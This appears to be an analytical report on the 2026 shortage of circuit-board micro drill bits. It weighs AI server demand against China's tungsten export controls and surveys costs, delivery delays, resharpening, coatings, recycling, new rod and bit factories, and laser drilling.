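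The controls could have kept Jinzhou busy if Japanese and Taiwanese bit makers could not get rods and their customers turned to China. This may well have happened after Sumitomo began refusing orders. It is a less convincing explanation for March, when Topoint was also operating near full capacity and still had rods to grind.

The controls can also hurt Chinese bit makers, because many of them rely on Japanese rods for the narrowest sizes. The lack of stock in July may reflect this as well as strong demand. However, the same industry sources thought Chinese rods could fill most of the gap.

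### Stockpiling

One of Cailianshe's sources said board makers were buying more bits and materials than they needed in July because they feared worse shortages. This can make a shortage look much worse for a while. Suppose a board maker normally keeps one month's supply of bits and decides to build up to two months' supply over a quarter. It has to buy four months' worth of bits in three months, so its orders rise by a third even though it drills no more holes. Once it has the extra stock, its orders fall back to their usual level.

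This extra demand is consistent with both explanations. A board maker might stockpile because it has won a large order for AI servers, or because it has heard that Sumitomo is about to stop supplying rods. The July rumour gave companies a reason to buy early even though it was false.

Some small and mid-sized miners had also stockpiled ore in Southeast Asia and Africa during the price rally, and SMM reports that they were struggling to sell it in October. The price of European carbide scrap fell almost 19% in a month. Both suggest that part of the earlier rush to buy tungsten was temporary. The same may be true of drill bits, but Topoint forecast a long shortage well before the buying that Cailianshe described, so stockpiling is unlikely to have started the shortage.

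### How far the effects can be separated

AI demand explains the shortage of high-end bits up to the spring of 2026 better than China's tungsten controls do. Evertiq's *PCB, copper &amp; laminate supply update* (2026) describes glass cloth as the main bottleneck in November, with prices rising every month, and reports that even ordinary laminate was becoming scarce as manufacturers moved capacity to materials for AI. Stokel-Walker adds that fast signals are increasing demand for very smooth copper foil. These materials go into the same boards and became scarce even though they contain no tungsten, so AI demand can outrun supply in this industry without the export controls.

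The controls better explain most of the difference between tungsten prices in China and elsewhere, and the trouble at Japanese rod makers. They also made it harder for bit makers to respond to demand. A company can order more grinding machines, but it cannot make 0.15 mm bits with them unless it can get suitable rods.

From the spring of 2026 both causes contributed to the shortage, and it makes little sense to give each a percentage. In an invented example, bit makers can produce 100 narrow bits and customers want 80. AI servers then raise demand to 120, while a lack of rods cuts production to 90, leaving customers 30 bits short. They would be 20 short without the controls, and not short at all without the AI boom. The controls therefore increase the shortage by half, but they could have caused one alone only if spare capacity had been smaller or the loss of rods larger.

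The real numbers for narrow bits are unclear, but Japan's imports may soon provide a test of whether China's export controls are causing the shortage. China resumed some exports of tungsten carbide to Japan in August. If those shipments continue and Sumitomo starts accepting new orders, any remaining shortage of narrow bits will be much harder to blame on China.

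## Whether the shortage has slowed AI hardware production

The evidence that the drill bit shortage reduced the number of AI servers is weak. By the autumn of 2026, board makers were paying more for bits and struggling to get the best ones, but this added very little to the cost of AI servers. Circuit boards were also arriving late, though mostly for other reasons.

### Higher costs

Drill bits probably account for 1 to 5% of the cost of an AI server's circuit boards. 李爱中's *AI抢完内存，开始抢汽车和医院的产线* (2026), a blog post on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the boards in one rack of Nvidia's Rubin servers at about $117,000 and those in a rack of the previous generation at about $35,000. Each rack holds 18 servers and the switches that connect them. The brokers' forecast for 2026 implies that drilling the boards for one AI server uses about 260 bits at 2.4 yuan each, or roughly 620 yuan.

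| | Previous generation | Rubin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boards per rack | 250,000 yuan | 840,000 yuan |
| Boards per server | 14,000 yuan | 47,000 yuan |
| Drill bits per server | 620 yuan | 620 yuan |
| Bits as a share of board cost | 4.4% | 1.3% |

The Rubin share is probably too low, because Rubin boards are harder to drill than the average board in the forecast. But the brokers may have meant a bigger machine, with eight processors instead of four, which would halve both percentages. The share is similar across the whole market, at about 1%. Board makers worldwide sell roughly $80 billion of boards a year, and they spent about 6 billion yuan on bits in 2025.

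If bits make up a share s of a board's cost and their price rises to m times its old level, the board's cost rises by

s × (m − 1)

A tripling of bit prices would therefore add 2.6% to the cost of the Rubin boards and 8.8% to the cost of the older ones. It would add about $3,200 to the cost of a whole rack, which sells for millions of dollars, and that is too little to make anyone cancel an order.

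Laminate matters much more to a board maker's costs than drill bits do. The price of a standard-grade sheet rose from about 100 yuan to 400 in two years, according to a broker's note that 李爱中 cites. The note also says Panasonic told customers it would raise the price of some laminates for ordinary multilayer boards by 200% from January 2027.

### Longer delivery times

Board deliveries were already slow in June, when *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks* (Wang, 2026) described shortages spreading from advanced chips to circuit boards and small components. On 18 November, the Global Electronics Association, a US trade body, reported waits of 16 to 20 weeks or more for boards with many layers in its industry alert, *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026).

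North American board makers took 56.1% more orders in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, but shipped only 13.3% more. Companies in the car, industrial, medical, defence and telecommunications industries told an industry association that they were waiting longer for boards and having trouble securing them. Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026) reports that the association blames hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, for reserving the available supply and delaying other customers' orders. The association expects the shortage to last at least through the first half of 2027, with little relief before the middle of 2028.

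On this account, AI companies are causing the board shortage but are also the customers best protected from it. A typical board has about 12 layers, while AI servers are moving to boards with 40 to 60 layers or more. A 48-layer board uses about four times as much glass cloth, resin and copper foil per square metre as a 12-layer one, so even a modest number of AI boards leaves much less material for other buyers.

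The gap between orders and shipments is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States makes only about 3% of the world's boards, according to Cailianshe, and Asia makes more than 90%, so North American figures are a poor guide to the factories that supply most AI servers. Orders can also exceed real needs, because a worried customer may place the same order with two board makers and later cancel one. The association advises against double-booking and acknowledges that demand could fall in 2027 if customers have been buying early.

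The monthly figures also vary widely. Shipments in September were 6.4% lower than a year earlier, according to the Global Electronics Association's *North American PCB Orders Surge as September Shipments Fall 6.4%* (2026). In October they were 40.3% higher than a year earlier, as Evertiq's *North American PCB shipments up 40% in October* (2026) reports, but only 11.3% higher than in September. If all three figures are right, shipments in October 2025 were about a quarter lower than in September 2025, so much of the 40.3% increase reflects a weak month the year before. New orders fell by more than a third between September and October 2026. Even so, over three months the industry took $1.60 of orders for every dollar of boards it shipped.

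Some customers face waits far longer than 20 weeks. Didrik Bech, a board member of the circuit board supplier Confidee, told Evertiq in July that a major Chinese maker of AI boards could not fill orders received after 10 July until at least 2028. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reports that one supplier cited waits of up to 30 months for some orders, and that HP and Dell were struggling to secure boards for 2027. 李爱中 also gives a figure of 30 months, but for some laminates, so one of the two accounts may have confused the board with its raw material. The longer waits may apply only to customers who have not reserved factory space. If so, a new AI company without a reservation could wait as long as a maker of hospital equipment.

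The association and the suppliers stand to gain from warnings of a shortage. 李爱中 objects that a trade body tends to exaggerate in its members' favour, and the alert does ask governments to extend their chip subsidies to circuit boards, speed up permits and pay for testing alternative materials. Confidee sells boards, and so does NCAB, whose *PCB supply chain outlook* (2026) called material availability the most critical issue. Customers who fear a shortage order earlier and argue less about the price.

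But this objection does not refute the warning. The association also advises that new factories should be able to survive a fall in demand, which would be odd in a pure sales pitch. Some buyers, who gain nothing from higher prices, describe the same shortage.

Evertiq's, Cailianshe's and 李爱中's accounts of the alert do not mention drill bits. According to Cailianshe, the association named glass fibre, resin, copper foil and production equipment as the real limits on supply. "Production equipment" might loosely include bits, but it more naturally means drilling machines, presses and plating lines.

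### Lost output

The clearest case of lost output is in medical equipment. In October Canon said that a shortage of circuit boards, electronic components and other parts had delayed the recovery of its production of medical scanners, including X-ray and MRI machines. According to 李爱中, Canon doubled its estimate of lost sales for 2026 to about 90 billion yen and did not expect normal production until 2027. A company has little to gain from giving investors such news, though it may prefer to blame its suppliers rather than its own planning. The estimate covers all the missing parts, so it is unclear how much of the 90 billion yen is due to circuit boards.

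The best-known reported delay in AI hardware involves Nvidia's Kyber rack, which would connect 144 processors so that they can work almost as one. On 6 July the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Kyber would be delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because manufacturers were struggling to make its midplane, a large upright circuit board with servers plugged into one side and switches into the other. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料：英伟达Kyber NVL144机架延迟超12个月，因“PCB中板制造困难”*, the same job would take more than 20,000 copper cables.

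This midplane is close to the limit of what board makers can produce. It has 78 layers, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together. The design combines M9 laminate, quartz cloth and PTFE, and its wires are at most 0.025 millimetres wide.

*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed. Nvidia has an obvious reason to deny such a report, since customers might postpone their orders or consider a rival's machines. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites companies in Taiwan's server supply chain that did not expect the reported delay to affect Nvidia's chip plans or the global supply of servers. These companies sell parts to Nvidia, so they are not neutral either.

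Even if SemiAnalysis was right, the difficulty of making the board is a separate problem from the shortage of drill bits. A manufacturer with unlimited bits would still have to line up 78 layers, drill cleanly through quartz and plate very deep holes evenly. 龙's account of the claim does not mention a lack of bits.

The midplane could still make the bit shortage worse. A manufacturer uses up bits on every board it drills, including those that fail inspection, so

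bits per good board = bits per board ÷ yield

where the yield is the share of boards that pass. If a board takes 600 bits and half of the boards fail, each good one costs 1,200 bits. A factory learning to make a new design can therefore use a great many bits while delivering very few boards.

A delay to Kyber would not necessarily reduce the number of AI processors that Nvidia sells. SemiAnalysis expected the company to sell more of its existing Oberon racks instead. The chips would still reach data centres, but in smaller groups of directly connected processors, which is a real disadvantage for training very large models. SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap design that placed two Oberon racks back to back, because cloud companies disliked its odd layout and the maintenance it required. James (2026) concluded in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed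 to 2028* that this left Nvidia without a proven way to go beyond Oberon.

In these cases no company named drill bits as the cause of a delay. Canon blamed boards and other components, and Nvidia said there was no delay. The direct complaints about bits come from bit makers such as Topoint, which could not meet demand for its best coated bits. That unmet demand makes lost output plausible, but it does not show whether customers stopped drilling, bought bits elsewhere, or only wanted to build up stock. A board maker may also have told its customers privately that it had run out of bits.

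If the shortage held back AI hardware production, it probably slowed growth rather than reducing output. Sales at Jinzhou's parent company were rising fast, and board makers would be unlikely to buy so many more bits if they were making fewer boards.

### Why a cheap part can stop a factory

A board maker cannot replace missing bits with extra copper or laminate. It needs all of them for every board, so its output depends on whichever runs out first:

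output = the smallest of the numbers of boards that its laminate, machines, bits and other inputs allow

Suppose a factory has enough laminate for 1,000 boards a week, enough machine time for 900 and enough drill bits for 950. It makes 900 boards, because machine time is the limit. Its purchasing manager may truthfully describe bits as scarce, but more bits would not increase output. If the bit supplier then cuts deliveries so that the factory has enough for only 800 boards, it loses 100 boards a week. The missing bits might be worth 60,000 yuan and the lost boards more than a million.

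That difference in value also gives the factory a strong reason to keep running. It can pay several times the usual price for bits and still make money on an expensive board. It can also drill more holes with each bit. For example, if it goes from 250 holes per bit to 300, the bits for 800 boards will drill 960. Some of those boards will fail inspection because their holes are rough or badly placed. A bit shortage may therefore lead to more rejected boards and slower drilling without the factory ever reporting a stoppage or blaming the bits.

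Makers of AI boards can outbid most other customers for drill bits because their boards sell for so much. But ordinary boards mostly use wider bits, which were less scarce, so outbidding their makers frees up few of the narrowest ones. The main competition for those is among makers of AI servers, network switches and chip substrates, all of whom can afford high prices.

Bits are small, so a factory can also store a month's supply, which gives it time to find another supplier. This helps less with the narrowest bits, because few companies can make them and a new supplier needs the board maker's approval.

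### Where drill bits rank among the shortages

Glass cloth was almost certainly a bigger problem than drill bits in late 2026. The ranking below is a judgment based on how many companies can supply each item, how easily a board maker can do without it, and how often the industry says it limits production.

| Rank | What is scarce | Who can supply it | When supply may improve |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glass cloth | A handful of companies; one dominates the type for chip substrates | Late 2027 to 2029 |
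| 2 | Very smooth copper foil | Several companies | Unclear; one new plant opens in 2031 |
| 3 | High-grade laminate | Several companies, which all need the cloth and foil | After cloth and foil |
| 4 | Approved factories and their machines | Few at the highest layer counts | 2027 to 2029 |
| 5 | Narrow, long and coated drill bits | A few large makers, mostly using Japanese rods | Around 2028 |

The cloth for chip substrates is the hardest to replace. It contains T-glass, which expands very little when heated and so keeps the substrate flat under a hot processor. The Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of it, according to 李爱中, and plans to raise its capacity to 3.6 times the current level by its 2029 financial year. Bech did not expect more capacity for glass cloth in general before late 2027. Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity*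 (2026) describes an analysis in which two board suppliers expected no significant easing before 2028.

Copper foil for fast signals has to be very smooth because these signals travel near the copper's surface and lose energy if it is rough. More companies can make this foil than can make T-glass, but new plants take years to build. Mitsui Kinzoku's plant in Malaysia will not start production until April 2031. 李爱中 gives monthly shortfalls of 1,500 tonnes of foil and 40 million metres of glass cloth. These are industry and broker estimates with unclear methods, so they are a poor basis for comparing the two shortages.

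Laminate makers are adding capacity in Thailand and elsewhere, but their new lines need the same cloth and foil. Board makers have the same problem. The association cites industry estimates that companies have spent at least $10 billion on new board factories in Southeast Asia in three years, and at least as much in China. According to 李爱中, specialised equipment takes 18 to 36 months to arrive and work properly, a new line needs another 18 to 24 months to reach a steady yield, and an AI customer may take 12 to 24 months to approve it. Some of these steps can overlap. Tongtai's drilling machine orders run to the end of 2027, which also suggests that machines are hard to get quickly.

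Existing factories cannot easily switch to making AI boards. Even during a global shortage, the Taiwanese board maker Unimicron is closing a plant in Geldern, Germany, and another board maker, Kubatronik, has filed for insolvency. The market research firm Yole expects sales of boards with at least 18 layers to grow by 15.7% a year through 2031, compared with 2.3% for boards with four to six layers.

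The insulating film in chip substrates is hard to rank. Ajinomoto supplies most of it, so a problem at that company could halt production at many substrate makers. But the association did not name the film among the main limits on supply, and relying on one big supplier does not necessarily mean the film is scarce.

Drill bits could arguably rank higher. Production of the rods for the narrowest bits is about as concentrated in Japan as production of T-glass, and the rod makers have had trouble getting tungsten, while Nittobo has no comparable problem with its raw material. But board makers can get by with fewer new bits by resharpening them or using them for longer, and they have no similar way to use less glass cloth. Chinese companies are also closer to making good rods than anyone seems to be to replacing Nittobo.

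The ranking may change as the other shortages ease. In the factory with enough machine time for 900 boards and enough bits for 950, new machines would raise output by only 50 boards before the bits ran out. If the new glass cloth and board factories start up as planned between 2027 and 2029, board makers will need many more bits, and the bit shortage, which now reduces their output only slightly, could reduce it a lot.

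## New supply, longer-lasting bits and other ways to drill

Board makers can ease the drill bit shortage soonest by getting more holes out of each bit, through resharpening and harder coatings. Building new bit and rod factories and winning customers' approval takes a year or two, and opening new tungsten mines takes longer.

### Resharpening

A drill bit wears almost entirely at the tip and loses very little carbide. To resharpen it, an operator grinds a thin slice off the end with a diamond wheel, leaving two fresh cutting edges. Resharpening uses no new tungsten and can start immediately. Topoint's plant in Thailand offered both resharpening and drilling services when it opened in late 2024, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 (2024).

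If a bit drills 250 holes in a hard board before it needs sharpening, resharpening it twice instead of once raises its total from 500 holes to 750, so the board maker needs a third fewer new bits.

But many board makers already resharpen their bits, so they can ease the shortage only by resharpening each bit more times. Each round shortens the bit. The web usually thickens towards the shank, so each round also lengthens the chisel edge, and the bit starts holes less accurately. The narrowest bits can snap during handling, and the long bits for thick boards have little length to spare. Resharpening therefore helps most with wider bits, which are the least scarce.

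### Recycling used tools in Japan

Japan has little tungsten ore but many worn-out carbide tools. Its toolmakers' association and economy ministry have greatly expanded a scheme to collect them, iNews24 reported in August, citing the broadcaster NHK. Small toolmakers have also been offering products that contain less tungsten.

Recyclers can treat carbide scrap in two ways. They can heat it in molten zinc, which combines with the cobalt and makes the carbide swell and crumble, then boil off the zinc to leave a powder of carbide and cobalt. This is relatively cheap, but the carbide grains stay the same size, so scrap from coarse-grained tools cannot become fine-grained drill rod. Recyclers can also dissolve the scrap chemically and turn it back into APT. This removes the impurities and lets a powder maker choose a new grain size, but it needs much of the same equipment as refining ore, and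 that equipment is scarce outside China.

Old drill bits are a poor source of tungsten scrap. In the earlier example of a bit with a steel shank, the carbide blank contains 0.27 grams of tungsten, and grinding removes almost half of it, leaving about 0.14 grams in the used bit. A recycler would need some 7 million of these bits to recover a tonne of tungsten, or about 330,000 solid carbide bits. Most of Japan's scrap has to come from larger tools, such as those that cut car parts.

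It is unclear how many tonnes the Japanese scheme collects. Recycling also recovers tungsten only from worn-out tools, which limits how far it can support growing production.

### The US ban on scrap exports

Since 27 August 2026, American companies have had to sell all their tungsten scrap to American buyers. The rule lasts a year, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Issues Temporary Export Allocation Requirements for Black Mass and Tungsten Scrap* (2026). It followed the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026) in July, which called for immediate action to secure critical minerals from waste, including old products and swarf, the fine waste from grinding. Sellers can ask for an exception if the rule causes them undue hardship, and the government can give them a temporary licence while it decides, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

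Japan bought 590 tonnes of this scrap in the first three months of 2026, almost 24 times as much as in the whole of 2025, 中财网 reported. If most of it was carbide, it contained about 500 tonnes of tungsten, slightly more than the tungsten in the 688 tonnes of APT that Japan reportedly bought from China in 2024. American scrap was therefore a serious substitute for APT, one of Japan's main raw materials from China, at least for a few months.

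The trade may have slowed before the ban. 中财网 gives total American scrap exports of 1,720 tonnes for January to March, while Argus' *US tungsten scrap export curbs raise concern* (2026) gives 2,183 tonnes for January to June. If both figures are right, exports fell by about 73% from the first quarter to the second.

The United States cannot process all the scrap it now keeps. Argus, a price reporting agency, found that most large American processors were already running near full capacity and had enough scrap for the next few months. On 31 July, scrap carbide tools cost $28–34 per pound, or about $62–75 per kilogram. That is about a fifth of the roughly $320 that the tungsten in a kilogram of carbide would have cost as APT in Rotterdam, which suggests a shortage of plants to process the scrap.

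(中财网 gives a much higher scrap price for May, $167.50 per pound, and also credits Argus. That is close to the price of the tungsten in APT, so it may refer to a purer material. It can hardly be the same product, because the July prices were only 12–13% lower than a month earlier.)

Traders expected the government to exempt scrap that foreign refiners process and send back, but one exporter still called the rule "a death sentence". The ban probably makes fine drill rods scarcer until new processing plants are built, which could take years. It takes raw material away from Japan, which makes nearly all the narrowest rods, and keeps it in a country that cannot use all of it.

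### Coated bits

Glass fibres are softer than tungsten carbide, but they scrape away the cobalt between its grains until the grains fall out. Some ceramic fillers are nearly as hard as the carbide and wear it down directly. A diamond coating covers the cobalt and is four or five times as hard as carbide, so it slows both kinds of damage. Diamond-like carbon, a softer coating without diamond's regular crystal structure, helps mainly by being slippery. The shavings slide out more easily and the bit stays cooler, so less resin melts and less copper sticks to the edges.

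A thicker coating takes longer to wear through but makes the edge rounder. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, each cutting edge removed a layer about 4 µm thick. A coating of 2 or 3 µm could blunt the edge enough that it pushes material instead of cutting it. Once a coating peels, the carbide underneath wears as fast as if it had never been coated.

Xinrui, the Chinese company that is also developing drill rods, said diamond-coated bits made by Huilian Electronics last 4.5 to 15 times as long as ordinary bits on M8 and M9 boards, 凤凰网 reported in July. Xinrui was planning to buy Huilian, so it has an interest in making the company look good. The reported claim doesn't include the bit diameter, board thickness, hole count or price. It is also unclear whether the ordinary bits had a cheaper coating, or how worn a bit had to be before the testers stopped.

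The lower end of the range is believable. If an ordinary bit makes 250 holes in one of the hardest boards, a bit that lasts 4.5 times as long would make about 1,100, roughly as many as an ordinary bit makes in an easy board. A bit that lasts 15 times as long would make 3,750. Zhou and colleagues stopped their experiments after 300 shallow holes, so their results cannot confirm either number.

Resharpening could also make the advantage much smaller than it sounds. A board maker can resharpen an ordinary bit twice, but grinding a diamond-coated bit removes the coating from part of the tip. If Xinrui's comparison didn't count resharpening, a diamond-coated bit would replace only 1.5 to 5 ordinary bits.

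Whether this saves money depends on the price. Coated bits in general cost three to five times as much as ordinary ones. The bit cost per hole, compared with that of an ordinary bit, is the price multiple divided by the life multiple:

| Price compared with an ordinary bit | 1.5 times the life | 4.5 times the life | 15 times the life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 5 times | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

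Diamond probably costs more than the average coating, since it has to grow for hours in a hot vacuum chamber. But a board maker that cannot get enough bits might accept a higher cost per hole. Even if diamond-coated bits last only 1.5 times as long, the board maker needs a third fewer bits, and so a third fewer rods, and stops its machines less often to change bits.

Coated bits are spreading faster than Guangdong Dtech expected. The company said they made up 49.5% of its bit sales in the first half of 2026, up from 35.4% in 2025. In its share prospectus, it had forecast 51.6% for 2030. Topoint aimed to get 55% of its sales from high-end coated bits in 2026, Wang reported.

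Diamond-coated bits are at an earlier stage. By mid-year, Dtech was supplying them for M9 and harder boards only in small batches. Xinrui had begun delivering 0.25 mm diamond-coated bits in volume, but AI boards increasingly need bits of 0.2 mm or less. Coating capacity is also limited, as Topoint found in March.

### New bit and rod factories

Bit makers are expanding quickly, and Chinese rod makers have started to follow.

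| Company | Product | Planned or reported capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dtech | Bits | Over 160 million a month, up from just over 100 million in July 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Topoint | Bits | At least 45 million a month, up from 35 million in April 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Xinrui | Rods | 20 million a month | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Xiamen Tungsten | Rods | 50 million a year more, or about 4 million a month | December 2027 |

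Topoint's plans have grown with the shortage. In October 2025 its general manager announced capital spending of NT$500–600 million for that year and an increase from 31 to 35 million bits a month by January, 鉅亨網 reported. On 6 November 2026 the company told investors that it would spend at least NT$3.6 billion in each of 2026 and 2027, according to 鉅亨網. The money will pay for bits and drilling services. Topoint is building new plants in Shanghai and in Zhongli, Taiwan.

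Three board makers are helping to pay for this expansion. According to PR Times' *Topoint Approves NT$600M Private Placement, Secures Investment from 3 Major PCB Firms* (2026), money from Unimicron, Gold Circuit and Zhen Ding will buy the Zhongli plant, which is to make micro drill bits and coated bits. Their investment suggests that they expect good bits to stay scarce. It is better evidence than a supplier's forecast, because board makers gain nothing from exaggerating a shortage of something they buy. They may also be investing for the financial return, since the bonds they are buying can convert into Topoint shares.

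Dtech added capacity for about 60 million bits a month in roughly a year, more than Topoint's entire planned capacity. Dtech builds its own machines, which lets it add capacity in steps of 10 million bits a month, as much as Topoint planned to add between April and December. Dtech's plant in Thailand makes 8 million bits a month and should eventually make 15 million.

These numbers include bits of every kind, but the narrowest ones also depend on better rods. The rod projects therefore matter more for AI boards. Xiamen Tungsten's subsidiary will spend 121.5 million yuan to make 50 million more rods a year, according to Securities Daily's *PCB产业链企业积极扩建钻针棒材项目* (2026). If each rod makes one bit, a year's extra output would supply Dtech's factories for less than ten days. The project's value depends on the quality of the rods, and it is unclear how narrow a bit they will suit.

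The planned date also doesn't include time for customer approval, which Dtech says takes a new bit supplier 6 to 12 months. If bits made from new rods take as long to approve, few of Xiamen Tungsten's extra rods will be used to drill AI boards before the second half of 2028.

Two other Chinese projects illustrate the same difficulty. Jinzhou's parent company is spending 131 million yuan on a rod factory in Zhuzhou, but the upgrade is for rods more than 1.15 mm in diameter, which the company classes as medium and large, so it probably does little for the narrowest bits. Another toolmaker, Huarui Precision, wants to replace imported high-end rods, but in October customers were testing its rods and it was still adjusting the process.

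Securities Daily also credits the research firm Prismark with a forecast that the world market for these rods will grow from 6 billion yuan in 2025 to 10 billion in 2030. Those numbers closely match the forecast for finished bits in Dtech's prospectus. Bit makers cannot spend as much on rods as they earn from bits, so the newspaper has probably confused the two markets, and the rod market is likely to be much smaller.

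The plans of Union Tool and the Japanese rod makers are less clear. Sumitomo Electric has the technology and the customers to expand, but it has little reason to build another furnace while it cannot get enough tungsten for its existing ones.

### Laser drilling

Lasers need no tungsten bits and have already replaced drills for shallow holes. The board maker first opens a small window in the top layer of copper, by etching or with an ultraviolet laser. A very short infrared pulse then turns the resin below into vapour, which shoots out through the window. One or two more pulses clear away the residue. Mirrors steer the beam from hole to hole, so a machine can make hundreds of holes per second, compared with only a few for a mechanical spindle.

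An ultraviolet laser can cut copper as well, and can drill through a thin board. Depth is the main obstacle. In a hole 0.2 mm wide and 5 mm deep, vapour from the bottom has to travel 25 times the hole's width to get out. Some of it settles on the walls, which also absorb part of the beam before it reaches the bottom. Each pulse therefore removes less material than the one before, and more heat spreads into the surrounding resin.

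Designers could avoid deep holes by building the board a layer at a time and stacking shallow laser vias. AI boards already use some stacked vias. Replacing every deep hole in a thick board this way would save a few hundred drill bits, but the factory would have to press, drill and plate the board again for each layer. That would be very expensive, because it would take far more time on the presses and plating lines and more boards would be lost. If 98% of boards survived each round, only 67% would survive 20 rounds.

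Dtech is developing laser drills, although they compete with its main product. Customers have accepted some of its machines, but those for the smallest holes were still prototypes in mid-2026. Kuo reported that board makers had filled Tongtai's order book through 2027, which suggests they did not expect lasers to take over the deep holes soon.

### Mines and refineries outside China

China has 53% of the world's tungsten reserves, according to China Money Network, but does 79% of the mining, so other countries have room to mine more. Spain and Portugal are reviving projects, and Australia is reviving one at the Dolphin mine on King Island, near Tasmania. The European Union is supporting mining, refining and recycling.

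One mine could produce more tungsten in a year than all the circuit board drill bits sold in a year contain. Almonty Industries planned for the first phase of its Sangdong mine in South Korea to produce about 2,300 tonnes of tungsten trioxide a year, which contains roughly 1,800 tonnes of tungsten. The bits sold in 2025 contained an estimated 950 tonnes. It is unclear how close Sangdong was to its planned output in late 2026.

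But the mine produces concentrate, and the few refiners outside China that could turn it into APT can take on few new contracts. A new mine without such a contract may have to sell its concentrate to China at a much lower price. That would increase the supply of Chinese APT, which foreign rod makers still could not buy freely. A new refinery in Europe, Japan or South Korea would help these rod makers more than another mine would.

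A Chinese-controlled company opened the Boguty mine in Kazakhstan in 2025. Its ore adds to production outside China but does little to reduce buyers' dependence on Chinese companies. Later that year, an American investor agreed to develop two other Kazakh deposits, but these are years from production.

Investing in new supply is risky because much of the high price outside China depends on Chinese policy. If China lifted its controls, the Rotterdam price of about $3,000 per mtu and the Chinese price of about $1,000 would converge again, and a refinery that needed $2,000 to break even could fail within months of opening. Lenders therefore usually want new projects to have long contracts with a minimum price, or government help. The exchange operator CME Group plans to launch tungsten futures, which would let a mining company fix the price of its output in advance if enough companies trade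 them.

### Who gains

Chinese companies are likely to gain from the shortage, probably more in rods than in bits. Jia Pang of Frost & Sullivan expected the cuts at Japanese suppliers to speed up the testing and adoption of Chinese rods. Several people in the industry told Cailianshe the same. Most of them work for companies that would benefit, but their reasoning is sound, because a board maker that can't get its usual bits has good reason to test others. Stokel-Walker goes further and describes a Chinese race to corner the market in micro drill bits and smooth copper foil.

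China's export controls make this outcome more likely, but they are not the only cause. Dtech was gaining market share before the stricter rule for Japan, and it can add machines faster than its rivals. Its sales outside mainland China rose from 8.8% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 11.6% a year later, though part of that increase may have come from its purchase of MPK Kemmer, a German bit maker.

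Taiwanese bit makers could keep most of their customers and still become more dependent on China. One of them, Topoint, can buy Chinese rods without an export licence, and it may have to if Japanese rods stay scarce. That would protect its sales for now, but China's commerce ministry could add rods to the control list at any time.

Some of the new supply outside China comes from Chinese companies. Dtech's bits from Thailand and Germany may help a board maker avoid tariffs or long deliveries, but they don't help a government that wants suppliers China cannot influence. Topoint's factory in Zhongli and Japanese recycling do more for that aim. The American scrap ban works against it, at least until the United States can process more of its own scrap.

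Who supplies the rods for the narrowest bits depends on whether Chinese rods pass customers' tests before Japanese rod makers find enough tungsten. Xinrui's rods for 0.2 mm bits were in testing in July 2026, so board makers could be using bits made from them by mid-2027. Rods for 0.15 mm bits that are at least 35 times as long as they are wide will probably take longer. Dtech notes that board makers are reluctant to change suppliers once they have approved one. The Japanese companies could therefore lose some of these customers permanently, even if China lifts its controls.
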